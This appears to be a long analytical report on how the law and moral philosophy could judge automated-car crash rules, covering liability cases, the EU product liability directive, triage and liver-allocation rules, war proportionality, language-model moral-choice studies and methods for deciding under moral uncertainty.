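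Ford argued on appeal that almost any design decision disregards some possible injury, because a safer alternative nearly always exists. The court agreed that the law should refer to probable rather than possible injury, but thought the jury had not been misled, because jurors had heard that Ford did not have to build the safest possible car. A 0.40 risk of death is serious enough for a claimant to argue that the company consciously disregarded it. The company's best answer is that it was comparing lives with lives. A document comparing 0.40 expected deaths with 0.60 supports that answer, while one comparing $4 million with $6 million looks much like what the court condemned in Ford.

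### Viscusi's mock jurors

General Motors had a similar experience in 1999, when a Los Angeles jury ordered it to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages for a fuel-tank fire, a sum later reduced to about $1 billion. An engineer's memo from 1973 had valued preventing such fires at $2.20 per new car, while moving the tank would have cost $8.59. One juror said, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." Viscusi objects that the memo's valuation was simply too low. At $7 million per death, he calculates, moving the tank would have been worth $77 a car.

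*Corporate Risk Analysis* tested whether a better analysis would help. Viscusi gave almost 500 jury-eligible Americans a description of a car accident in 2000. A company could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing its cars' electrical system for $40 million, or $4 million per life, but did not. The victims' families had already received $800,000 in compensation. Different groups read different accounts of how the company had decided. A follow-up study with 206 people added the last two accounts in the table.

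| What the company did | Participants favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000 | about the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $3 million, as regulators then did | no lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

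The company did worst when it used the government's own method. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated the $3 million figure as an anchor and felt they had to exceed it to make the company take more care. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun finds the general result unsurprising after the Pinto controversy. The experiment is limited because participants read a short summary, heard no defence lawyer and answered without deliberating with other jurors.

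The last version is the most relevant to a harm-minimising rule because it was the only one in which the company explained that it had chosen other changes that might save more lives at less cost. It also produced the lowest share of punitive awards. But that company was still saving money, and no version described a company that endangered one person solely to protect others. Jurors might therefore be more lenient towards option B than towards the companies in these versions, or harsher because the car steered at someone who was safe.

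Hindsight would affect such a trial unusually, because jurors could more easily see the people whom the rule protected. Frank Easterbrook, an American judge, observed in a case about an escalator's emergency stop button that the injured passenger appears in court as "a person, not a probability", while jurors never see the people whom the button protects. Here, the three people crossing survived because the car swerved, and the manufacturer could call them as witnesses.

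Companies may conclude that writing nothing down is safest. General Motors told employees to avoid words such as "defect". The company linked its faulty ignition switches to at least 13 deaths, and its internal inquiry into them described meetings at which everyone nodded at a proposal and nobody acted on it. Viscusi suspects that fear of lawsuits contributed to this culture, though he acknowledges that nobody has established the link. Makers who avoided discussing a crash rule would be more likely to choose a bad one.

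### Airbags

Carmakers already sell airbags, which save many people and kill a few. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives in the United States between 1987 and 2017. Between 1990 and 2008 they killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes, most of them children and infants. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving compared crash software with airbags.

Airbags saved roughly 170 people for each person they killed. In the three-option case, choosing B instead of A prevents 0.60 expected deaths and causes 0.40, a ratio of only 1.5 to 1. Airbags also endanger the people they are meant to protect, and parents can reduce the danger by putting a child in the back seat. The bystander gets no protection from the swerve and cannot opt out of it.

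Early American airbags inflated very forcefully because the federal test required them to protect an adult man without a seat belt. That force killed some children and short adults, who sat closer to the airbag or lower down. Although airbags saved more lives than they took, regulators allowed weaker ones from 1997 and later required designs that adapt to the occupant. A regulator that found the same kind of people dying under a crash rule could likewise demand slower driving near pavements before accepting those deaths in exchange for a lower total.

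German courts also ask whether a safer design was available. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice considered a BMW whose side airbags had inflated without a collision as it drove over rough ground, which the driver blamed for a stroke. The court held that a manufacturer must take every safety measure that is technically possible and reasonable. If a danger remains, the manufacturer must weigh it against the product's benefits before selling the product, and must warn users, although such a warning does not protect pedestrians.

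### The European directive of 2024

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the European Union's product liability rules of 1985. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so cars sold before then stay under the old rules. It expressly treats software as a product and lets any natural person who suffers damage claim, including a bystander. The claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

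Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The bystander's family would argue that people are entitled to expect cars not to drive at them on a pavement. The manufacturer would reply that the public is entitled to expect cars that endanger as few lives as possible. Unlike the American restatement, the directive does not require the family to identify a better design, so B is riskier for manufacturers in Europe than in the United States.

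The directive also makes a defect easier to prove:

- If the claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.
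- The court also presumes a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

Manufacturers can rebut all these presumptions. The presumption about obvious malfunction would not help the bystander's family, because the car worked as its makers intended. The family would benefit from the presumption about mandatory rules if the software gave the passenger's life extra weight, since European approval rules forbid that.

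Proof is hardest when the rule is learned. With a network like Tesla's, disclosure might produce only millions of numbers. The court can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form it can understand, but the company may not know why the network made the car swerve. The family's experts would then have to infer the rule from simulations. In an American court, the family might also have to show that a differently trained network would have braked without being more dangerous in other situations. Under the directive, they could instead argue that the network's complexity makes proof excessively difficult and rely on the presumption, provided they can show that a defect is likely.

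The manufacturer has a defence if the defect results from complying with legal requirements, but only where the law left no choice. The present European approval rules arguably permit all three options, so a company that chose B could not claim that the law required it. If a legislature required B, the defence would probably succeed, and the family would have to seek compensation from another source. A legislature that fixes the rule therefore also needs to decide who will compensate the people harmed under it.

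The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and made it easier to show that a company's fault led to what its system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so fault-based claims still depend on each country's law.

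### Keepers and insurers

In many countries, the bystander's family could claim compensation without first pursuing the manufacturer. In Germany, for example, a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for deaths and injuries caused by its operation, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. Only force majeure removes that liability, and people crossing a road would almost certainly not qualify. The keeper must have insurance, and the family can claim directly from the insurer. For accidents caused by automated driving, the law caps payments for death and injury at €10 million per event, twice the usual limit.

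In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer liable if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim's family therefore doesn't have to argue about how the neural network worked. Any such dispute takes place later, between two companies that can afford experts.

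These systems pay the victim under A, B or C, although an injured person's own carelessness can reduce the payment. They also influence which rule manufacturers choose. If an insurer cannot prove a defect, it passes the payments on through premiums, and fleets with cheaper claims will pay less. That restores the incentive to endanger people whose families would receive little. German law strengthens this incentive because compensation for a death consists largely of the financial support that relatives have lost, so insurers pay very little when someone without dependants dies.

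### Safe harbours and compensation without fault

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving thought ordinary product liability principles should apply to automated cars, and wanted manufacturers to keep improving systems they had already sold. The American Association for Justice's *Driven to Safety* (2017) also argues that the courts can adapt, as they did with earlier technologies. The association represents trial lawyers, who earn their living from liability cases, but it accepts that strict liability may one day be more efficient.

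Viscusi proposes a safe harbour, a legal protection that companies could get only if they used the government's procedure for analysing risks and the government's value of a statistical life. If the analysis showed that a safety feature was not worth its cost, the company could present the analysis in court, but the claimant could not introduce it first. A company that rejected a feature its own analysis supported would get no protection. In a stronger version, companies would submit their analyses to the Department of Transportation for approval and could use that approval as a defence to claims of negligence.

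This would encourage manufacturers to examine their crash rules openly, but approval should cover only what the regulator has actually decided. *Polishing up the Pinto* notes that it is not unusual for a product that meets federal standards to be defective. The US Supreme Court did block a claim over a car without a driver's airbag in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), because the regulator had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraint systems. No regulator has made such a decision about options A, B and C. A safe harbour limited to punitive damages would be easier to justify, because it would protect a company that had compared the risks honestly while still allowing the bystander's family to claim compensation.

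That claim need not imply that the company chose wrongly. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a ship's crew kept it tied to a dock during a storm, and the ship battered the dock. Minnesota's supreme court thought the crew had acted prudently but ordered the ship's owner to pay for the damage, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. The bystander's family can make a similar argument. The comparison is imperfect because the swerve benefits the people crossing the road, and nobody would ask them to pay.

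A public fund could pay instead. Since 1974, New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and in return they largely give up the right to sue. The United States has a narrower scheme for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax on each dose, and Germany compensates people harmed by vaccines that its authorities recommend. Anyone who defends option B by comparing it to compulsory vaccination should therefore accept a duty to compensate the bystander's family.

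Compensating the victims would cost little per car. If 1,000 dilemmas like the three-option case arose each year in 12 trillion miles of driving, and every car chose B, about 400 bystanders would die. At $10 million each, a worldwide fund would need $4 billion a year, or a levy of about $3.30 on a car that drives 10,000 miles a year. If dilemmas were ten times as common, the levy would be about $33.

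The main objection to the fund is that a company protected from lawsuits has less reason to prevent crashes. A flat levy would charge a careful manufacturer as much as a careless one, so the fund would have to charge each company according to how often its cars kill or injure people. It could also pay the same amount for every death, whatever the victim earned, so that no manufacturer would save money by endangering poorer people.

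## Similar rules in triage, organ allocation, weapons and language models

Hospitals, transplant services and armies already use rules that affect who is likely to die. Language models also give answers about whom to save when researchers make them choose, although nobody wrote a rule for this. These cases help to separate three possible objections to option B: that the car harms somebody instead of withholding help, that no public body adopted the rule, and that nobody could examine the rule before it killed someone.

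### Triage in intensive care

When a hospital has too few intensive-care beds, doctors practise triage, which means deciding whom to treat first. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Germany had no law on this. Doctors relied on guidelines in which DIVI, an association of intensive-care specialists, advised them to prioritise patients by their chance of surviving the acute illness. People with disabilities feared that doctors would underestimate their chances, and complained to the constitutional court that parliament had failed to protect them.

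The Federal Constitutional Court's *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021) held that parliament had violated the ban on disadvantaging people because of a disability. The court accepted the triage guidelines' main criterion because it doesn't involve appraising "the worth of a human life". But it objected to using long-term life expectancy, since doctors would then regularly put people last if a disability shortened their lives, or seemed to. The guidelines left room for this mistake. For example, they treated frailty as a bad sign, and a frailty scale may give a worse score to anybody who needs daily assistance.

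The judges repeated the airliner judgment's principle that dignity forbids weighing life against life, but added that this does not stop parliament from setting criteria for distributing scarce treatment.

Germany's parliament set rules for triage in December 2022, in section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act. The law made the patient's current and short-term chance of survival the only criterion, and doctors could not count disability, age or frailty against anyone. Two experienced specialists had to examine the patients independently and agree. If they disagreed, a third specialist joined them and the majority decided. Doctors also could not take a bed from one patient to give it to another with a better chance of survival.

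Suppose two patients will die without intensive care. With it, one has a 0.7 chance of survival and the other has a 0.4 chance. If they arrive together, section 5c gives the last bed to the first patient, which saves the most lives on average. If the patient with the 0.4 chance is already in the bed, that patient keeps it, even though giving it to the other would save 0.3 more lives on average. Parliament thus chose to minimise harm among people who are waiting but to protect anyone already being treated. Hübner and White's proposal for cars has the same structure, and the bystander in option B is in a similar position to the patient in the bed.

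German law is stricter with cars than with doctors in one respect. The court allowed doctors to consider another illness if it significantly lowered the patient's chance of surviving intensive care, but a car that must endanger one person or another may not consider age or health. One good reason for the difference is that doctors examine the individual, while a car would have to guess from the average for people who look similar.

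### Why the triage law failed

In September 2025, the same court declared section 5c void after doctors filed a complaint arguing that it violated their freedom of conscience and their freedom to practise their occupation. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), the court rejected the conscience argument because the doctors had described their work in general rather than specific treatment decisions.

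The court accepted the second argument. Alpmann Schmidt's *Triage-Regelungen verfassungswidrig* (2026), a case note for law students, quotes the court's reasoning. Occupational freedom includes therapeutic freedom, which lets doctors decide whether and how to treat a patient without professional instructions from others. Section 5c restricted that freedom, and only a legislature with power over the subject may restrict it. The federal parliament may pass measures against communicable diseases, but the judges read this power as limited to containing or preventing them. Section 5c governed how doctors rationed beds after a pandemic had filled them, and it applied even to patients with a different illness. No other federal power covered it, so the matter belonged to the states.

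Because the law failed on this point, the court did not decide whether its criteria were acceptable. The ruling therefore does not support substantive objections to harm-minimising rules. Two of the eight judges dissented. The problem of legislative power would not arise for cars, since the Basic Law gives the federal parliament power over road traffic.

Some doctors do object to the substance. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the medical journal Hessisches Ärzteblatt, welcomed the ruling and said that no statute can ever regulate triage, because each case needs its own medical and ethical judgement. Germany's Ethics Commission said something similar about crashes. The argument is stronger for hospitals, where a doctor can make that judgement at the bedside, than for cars, where somebody has to decide in advance how the software will respond.

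The 2021 ruling still obliges lawmakers to protect disabled patients. Verfassungsblog's *Schutzpflicht mit 16 Adressaten* (2025) criticises the court for ordering "the legislature" to act and then, four years later, telling parliament it was not the competent legislature. Berlin's government said in November 2025 that it would work with the other states on a coordinated rule (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, 2025).

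In April 2026 the Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, was still asking for state laws. Its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* also proposes a stricter rule than section 5c. The alliance argues that if several patients have a real chance of surviving with treatment, doctors should not compare those chances, because the comparison invites discrimination. In the example above, the patients with chances of 0.7 and 0.4 would have equal claims to the bed. The alliance does not say how doctors should then choose between them. Drawing lots would treat them equally, but it would save 0.55 lives on average instead of 0.7.

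### Britain's liver transplant score

A transplant service has to choose between patients every time a donor dies. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* describes the system that Britain introduced in 2018 to gain more years of life from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. Previously, a liver went to a regional transplant centre, which usually gave it to the patient in greatest need. Under the new scheme, a computer ranks patients across the country by a transplant benefit score:

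score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues built one statistical model for survival on the waiting list and another for survival after a transplant. They then simulated how the scheme would have distributed livers among patients whose records they had not used to build the models. NHS Blood and Transplant explained to patients and doctors in *The new National Liver Offering Scheme* that the scheme's score uses 21 facts about the patient, including age, and 7 about the donor.

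Patients expected to die within days come first, whatever their score. Among most other patients, the scheme offers each liver from a brain-dead donor to the one with the highest score. Transplant centres still choose who receives livers from donors who died when their hearts stopped.

The score subtracts expected survival without a transplant from expected survival with one, because a patient who would do well after a transplant may also live for years without it. Suppose one patient would live 1,600 of the next 1,826 days with the liver and 1,200 without it, while another would live 1,500 days with it and 200 without it. The first patient would live longer after the operation, but the second gets the liver because that patient would gain 1,300 days, compared with 400 for the first.

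In 2024, researchers used records from Edinburgh's transplant unit to examine how the score treats people of different ages. Their 1,808 patients had equally severe liver disease in both age groups, yet the older group scored almost twice as high:

| Median prediction | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
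| Transplant benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

In its *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), the patient charity PSC Support quotes the conclusion that some older patients who were not ill enough to join the waiting list would have scored higher than many younger patients with very urgent disease.

The five-year limit explains much of this. A 30-year-old who would die tomorrow without a transplant but live another 40 years with one gains at most 1,826 days in the score, the same maximum as a 65-year-old who would live exactly five years with one. Counting all 40 years would favour the young patient, but it would also use long-term life expectancy, which the German court rejected for intensive care. No time limit is neutral between younger and older patients, so the choice of limit influences which patients get livers.

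The age difference may be justified, because if older patients die sooner on the waiting list, they need a liver sooner. After the scheme began, death rates became more equal across age groups and short-term mortality on the waiting list fell. But doctors tend to transplant the sickest patients before anyone can observe how long they would have survived, so predictions of survival without a transplant may be unreliable.

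NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that, before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of adult patients on the ordinary list died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining it. Since then the figure has varied between 6 and 12 per cent, so the improvement has not been steady. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

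The review also describes corrections to the algorithm. In September 2019, an update to the schemes for other organs introduced an "unexpected and untested change" into the liver scheme, which altered how many patients it identified for offers. The service removed the change after eight days. It updated the score's estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped considering whether a patient was in hospital. It also adjusted the algorithm after finding an unintended effect on patients with liver cancer.

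Some patients need a transplant because of conditions such as unbearable itching, for which the risk of dying is a poor measure of need. The scheme uses a random draw to send about a tenth of the livers at the ordinary stage to this group, which avoids having to compare itching with death. The Munich planner has a similar problem in comparing a lost leg with a death.

Seven years after the scheme began, patient groups were asking for the algorithm to be published and the age weighting to be reviewed. A formal review followed. In *NLOS*, PSC Support agrees with the review committee that the scheme must change, and says that people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease, wait longer than others. Statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant have begun to examine what effects the committee's recommendations would have.

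### Proportionality in war

Medical rules determine who gets help, but the law of war allows armies to kill civilians in some circumstances. Article 51(5)(b) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it accepts a rule of proportionality as part of customary law.

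The rule resembles the doctrine of double effect, because soldiers may not aim at civilians but may sometimes carry out attacks that they foresee will kill them. The rule does not minimise harm, because an attack that would kill four civilians may be lawful if its target is important enough, even though calling it off would kill none of them. Article 57(3) is closer to a harm-minimising rule. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one where an attack is expected to endanger civilians least.

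Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed in the late 2000s to build these limits into armed robots. He argued that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers in narrow settings, because they feel no anger and need not shoot first to protect themselves. His "ethical governor" is software that checks an attack before the weapon fires:

1. It blocks the attack if any rule prohibits it, for example because the target is in a cemetery.
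2. It also requires a positive instruction to attack, based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement.
3. It searches the available weapons and firing positions for a combination that would hit the target with little harm to civilians.
4. It blocks the attack if even the best combination would cause more harm than the target's military importance allows.

In the last step, somebody must state how important the target is and how many civilian deaths that importance can justify. That number plays the same role as a weight in a car's cost function.

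Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, distinguishes an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon that will harm the fewest civilians, and software may be able to help with it. Deciding whether the target is worth any civilian deaths is the hard problem, because there is no common unit for comparing the target's military value with civilian lives. Human Rights Watch similarly argued in 2012 that proportionality requires human judgement in each case.

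People also find the comparison difficult. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably assign different values to military advantage and civilian injuries. It proposed relying on the judgement of a "reasonable military commander". The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in 2013 that such a commander could set a cautious limit for each type of target before sending out the weapon.

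This answers Sharkey only if the limit stays valid. A bridge may matter a lot while tanks are approaching it and very little an hour after they have crossed. A commander who is watching can cancel the attack, but a weapon out of contact would still apply the old limit. This is less of a problem for cars, because the value of the lives in the three-option case does not change from hour to hour.

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. A group of government experts has worked on a draft text, but states disagree about whether any rules should be binding. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a rule.

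### Language models in the Moral Machine

Language models' answers favour some lives over others without a written rule to do so, and a car may learn similar preferences from recordings of human driving. In 2024, Kazuhiro Takemoto tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on written versions of the Moral Machine's dilemmas. Like the human players, the models broadly preferred to save people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from the players on some other choices, and the models' preferences were often stronger than the players'.

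Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto extended the test to 52 models in 2025. Among open models, larger ones tended to be closer to human opinion. Newer versions of a model were not consistently closer to it than older ones, and many models gave too much weight to particular principles. A manufacturer that built a language model into a car could therefore change whom the car endangers by installing an update.

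*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same approach with 10,000 scenarios for ordinary models and 5,000 for slower models that reason before answering. It measures how strongly each of the nine factors affects a model's choices and compares the results with the human ones:

distance = √Σ(*m*ₖ − *h*ₖ)²

Here *m*ₖ is the effect of factor *k* on the model's choices and *h*ₖ is its effect on people's choices. The distance measures how closely the model agrees with players of the game, which may not be what a legislature wants. The players favoured the young, with an effect of 0.49. A model that ignored age and matched the players on everything else would therefore have a distance of 0.49, while one that also shared their bias would have a distance of zero. But German law requires a car to ignore age, and most people chose to ignore it when Bigman and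 Gray gave them the option of equal treatment.

The wording of a dilemma can also change a model's answer. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) records 31 answers to trolley problems from one small model. Some recommended diverting the trolley and others said there was no single right answer, but both kinds often came with a stated confidence of 8. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives models dilemmas with pictures and varies the victims' race, sex and occupation. If pictures alter the answers, a written test is a poor guide to what a car with cameras would do.

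### How models trade lives between groups

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, estimated how models value different lives without using crashes. They repeatedly asked a model which of two outcomes it preferred, such as saving a certain number of people in one country or a different number in another. From its choices, they estimated an average utility μ and a variance σ² for each outcome. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

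P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For each country, they fitted a curve of the form *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utility of saving *N* lives, and used the curves to calculate exchange rates. For GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, saving one person in Japan was worth as much as saving roughly ten in the United States.

The logarithm can turn a slight preference into a large ratio. Suppose *a* is 0.1 for both countries, *b* is 0.23 higher for Japan, and every variance is 1. The exchange rate is then e^(0.23/0.1), or about ten to one, but a model offered one life in each country would choose the Japanese life only about 56 per cent of the time. Much of the ratio would come from the model's weak response to the number of lives, which is itself a serious fault in anything meant to minimise harm.

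The method also forces a choice between two outcomes, as the Moral Machine did, with no option to rate the lives as equal. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that models' apparent cultural values can vary with trivial features of a survey's format. An exchange rate from one set of questions is therefore weak evidence of what a model would do elsewhere, but it is still a reason to test for bias by nationality before giving a model any control over who gets help.

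Developers can also give a model an explicit rule. *CORDA* (2026) tests this by putting a ranked list of moral rules in the prompt. In its version of Thomson's footbridge case, the list ranks a prohibition on direct physical harm to humans above a rule to minimise the number of people harmed, so the model should not push the man. If a model refuses to answer, the test records the outcome of doing nothing, because that outcome was foreseeable. Hilgendorf reasons the same way about a car whose makers decline to decide.

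### What carries over to cars

| Rule | Effect on the people who lose | Who adopted it | Review before anyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5c on triage | Doctors withhold a bed | The federal parliament, without the power to do so | Doctors could challenge it in court before a shortage |
| Liver score | Another patient gets the liver | A public health body | Simulation with past patients |
| Proportionality | An attack kills civilians | States, by treaty | Article 36 of Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, but not to publish the result |
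| Language model's preference | Depends on what the model controls | Nobody | Cheap tests whose results vary with the wording |
| Option B | The car hits somebody who was safe | The manufacturer, unless the law decides | Simulation, if an authority asks for it |

The two medical rules offer little support for option B, because patients who miss out on a bed or a liver die of their illness, whereas the bystander would have been safe if the car had not swerved. The rules fit Hilgendorf's example of the three children better. All three are in the car's path, much as the patients are all waiting for the same bed, so a car that hits one child instead of three doesn't endanger anyone who was safe.

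Of these rules, only those in the law of war permit harm to people who were safe, and the civilians near a target usually had no say in the attacking state's decisions. A bystander on the pavement can at least vote for the parliament that regulates cars, so public adoption justifies a rule better on the road than in war. The liver scheme shows how much that justification depends on people understanding the rule. A public body adopted the scheme after simulations, yet patients were still asking for the algorithm years later.

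The liver scheme also had enough cases to reveal problems after it began. The service could follow 6,238 adult patients for a year after they joined the list and compare them with 2,808 who had joined earlier. But if there are about 1,000 genuine dilemmas a year across the world's roads, each regulator will see only a few, involving different manufacturers and software versions. A rule that wrongly endangered cyclists or people in poorer districts could remain in use for years without showing up in the accident figures. Regulators would have to look for such a pattern in simulations, changing one feature of a scene at a time, as Takemoto does with language models.

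## How to regulate while the moral question is open

Regulators have to approve or reject automated cars while informed people still disagree about option B, the swerve at the bystander. Philosophers have proposed methods of deciding for a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct, and for a state whose citizens firmly hold different theories.

### Acting on the likeliest theory

Suppose an official gives a probability of 0.5 to the view that cars should minimise total harm, 0.3 to maximin, and 0.2 to the view that cars should minimise total harm without endangering an uninvolved party. Philosophers call such probabilities credences. The simplest method is to act on the theory with the highest credence, which here means choosing B.

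MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object that the result depends on how finely we divide the theories. The official might split minimising total harm into two versions, one that counts only deaths and one that also counts injuries, and give each a credence of 0.25. Maximin would then be the most likely theory, so the car should brake, even though both versions still favour B and the official has learned nothing against either.

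Choosing the option most likely to be right solves this problem, because the two versions again add up to 0.5. But it ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a doctor who can give a drug to a human patient, give it to a chimpanzee, or split it between them, and who has no idea whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on either view, while each of the other choices is gravely wrong on one of them. Splitting it seems sensible, although the doctor is certain it is not the best choice.

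### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues would treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. We score how good each option is under each moral theory, multiply each score by our credence in that theory, and add up the results for each option. The best option has the highest total, which they call its expected choiceworthiness.

Their main argument is that people often cannot tell which kind of uncertainty they have. Someone may doubt whether a chicken is a person in the moral sense without knowing whether the doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if the right decision about eating chicken depended on which doubt it was. In 2017 Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim applied this approach to cars, asking how to program a vehicle when the person with the authority to choose its ethics is morally uncertain.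 They preferred calculating expected moral value to following the moral theory that seems most likely.

In the three-option case, we can score each option by its shortfall, which is how much worse it is than the best option under each theory. The penalty for endangering the uninvolved bystander is *k*.

| Theory | Credence | A: brake | B: pavement | C: barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the total | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
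| Maximin | 0.3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Minimise the total, but protect the uninvolved | 0.2 | 0.10 | *k* | 0 |
| Expected shortfall | | 0.12 | 0.06 + 0.2*k* | 0.14 |

Option B has the lowest expected shortfall only if *k* is below 0.30. Above that, the car should brake. Option A ranks first only under maximin, which the official thinks is probably wrong. But A is a good hedge because it isn't a serious mistake under any of the three theories.

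Counting the bystander's risk twice gives a penalty of 0.30. B then scores 0.80 instead of 0.40, which is 0.30 worse than C's 0.50. B is therefore the better option only if an uninvolved person's safety deserves less than double weight. There is no agreed method for setting the weight, and someone who believes in a strict right not to be hit would reject any finite figure.

Making *k* infinite would respect that belief, but it would also rule out B for an official who thought there was only a one-in-a-million chance that the right exists. MacAskill and colleagues call this the problem of fanaticism. If the official also gives a tiny probability to the view that failing to save the three people is infinitely wrong, then A and B both have infinite expected shortfalls, and the method cannot rank them. MacAskill and colleagues reply that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, for example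 if there is a small chance of an infinitely good heaven. They may be right that moral uncertainty is not to blame, but the official still does not know what to approve.

The table also assumes, less obviously, that a shortfall of 0.20 in one person's risk under maximin is equal to 0.20 expected deaths under the other theories. If maximin's shortfalls counted double, B would score 0.12 + 0.2*k* and lose to A for any positive *k*.

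### When theories share no scale

When theories cannot be compared in this way, MacAskill and colleagues borrow methods from voting. The Borda rule uses only each theory's ranking of the options. Under each theory, an option gains a point for every option ranked below it and loses one for every option ranked above it. We then weight the points by our credence in each theory and add them up. In the three-option case, B scores 0.6, C −0.2 and A −0.4, so the car swerves towards the bystander.

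If theories also measure how much better one option is than another, but not in shared units, MacAskill and colleagues rescale each theory's scores to have the same variance. This method again selects B, however large *k* is, because a theory with a credence of 0.2 gets a fifth of the influence no matter how badly B scores under it. This prevents fanaticism, but it also reduces "never drive at a bystander" to a fairly mild preference.

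The Borda rule can change its choice when near-identical options are added, which is a practical problem for cars because a planner compares many candidate paths, some of them nearly identical. Suppose it finds four slightly different ways to brake in its lane. C then scores 1.0, B scores 0.6 and each braking path scores −0.4, so the car steers into the barrier even though nothing of moral importance has changed. MacAskill and colleagues discuss the same flaw using a trolley switch that can be turned left or right with the same result. They solve it by giving each option a size, so that the four braking paths together count as much as one did before. An engineer would then have to decide what size to give each group of paths.

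### A parliament of theories

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord instead suggested imagining a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates debate, bargain and vote, so nobody has to put the theories on a common scale.

Majority votes between pairs of rules may not produce an overall winner. Suppose 48 delegates want to minimise total harm, 31 support maximin and 21 want to protect uninvolved people. Depending on their second choices, maximin could beat minimising the total by 52 votes to 48, minimising the total could beat protecting uninvolved people by 79 to 21, and protecting uninvolved people could beat maximin by 69 to 31. If the loser of each vote is eliminated, whoever sets the order of the votes can then determine which rule the car follows.

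Bargaining over several questions at once is more promising. Delegates who want to minimise the total could give up B, which would rarely matter, in return for lower speeds near crossings and permission to count people who are already in the car's path. Delegates who want to protect uninvolved people could accept both, since neither directs danger at somebody who was safe. The deal would look much like Hübner and White's proposal. However, this prediction rests on imagined delegates, and it would change if they were assumed to be tougher negotiators.

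### From one person's doubts to a divided public

These methods tell one person how to act on their own credences, but a regulator decides for millions of people, many of whom have no doubts. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021) shows how an AI system could represent moral uncertainty using a statistical model that sorts people into a few groups by the choices they make. In the paper's example of an imagined society where AI systems choose transport policies, a system that allowed for moral uncertainty sometimes chose differently from one that did not.

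The share of people who hold a moral view is not the probability that it is correct, so it would be a mistake to use that share as a credence. If 20 per cent of citizens think a car must never drive at a bystander, it does not follow that there is a 0.2 chance they are right. Weighting moral theories by how many people support them is a form of voting, so it needs a democratic justification.

Himmelreich concludes that automated vehicles pose mainly a political problem, and that society needs a compromise between people with different values. Geoff Keeling replies that a society could agree on an immoral rule, and that agreement would not make the rule acceptable. For example, a majority might want cars to spare people of high status.

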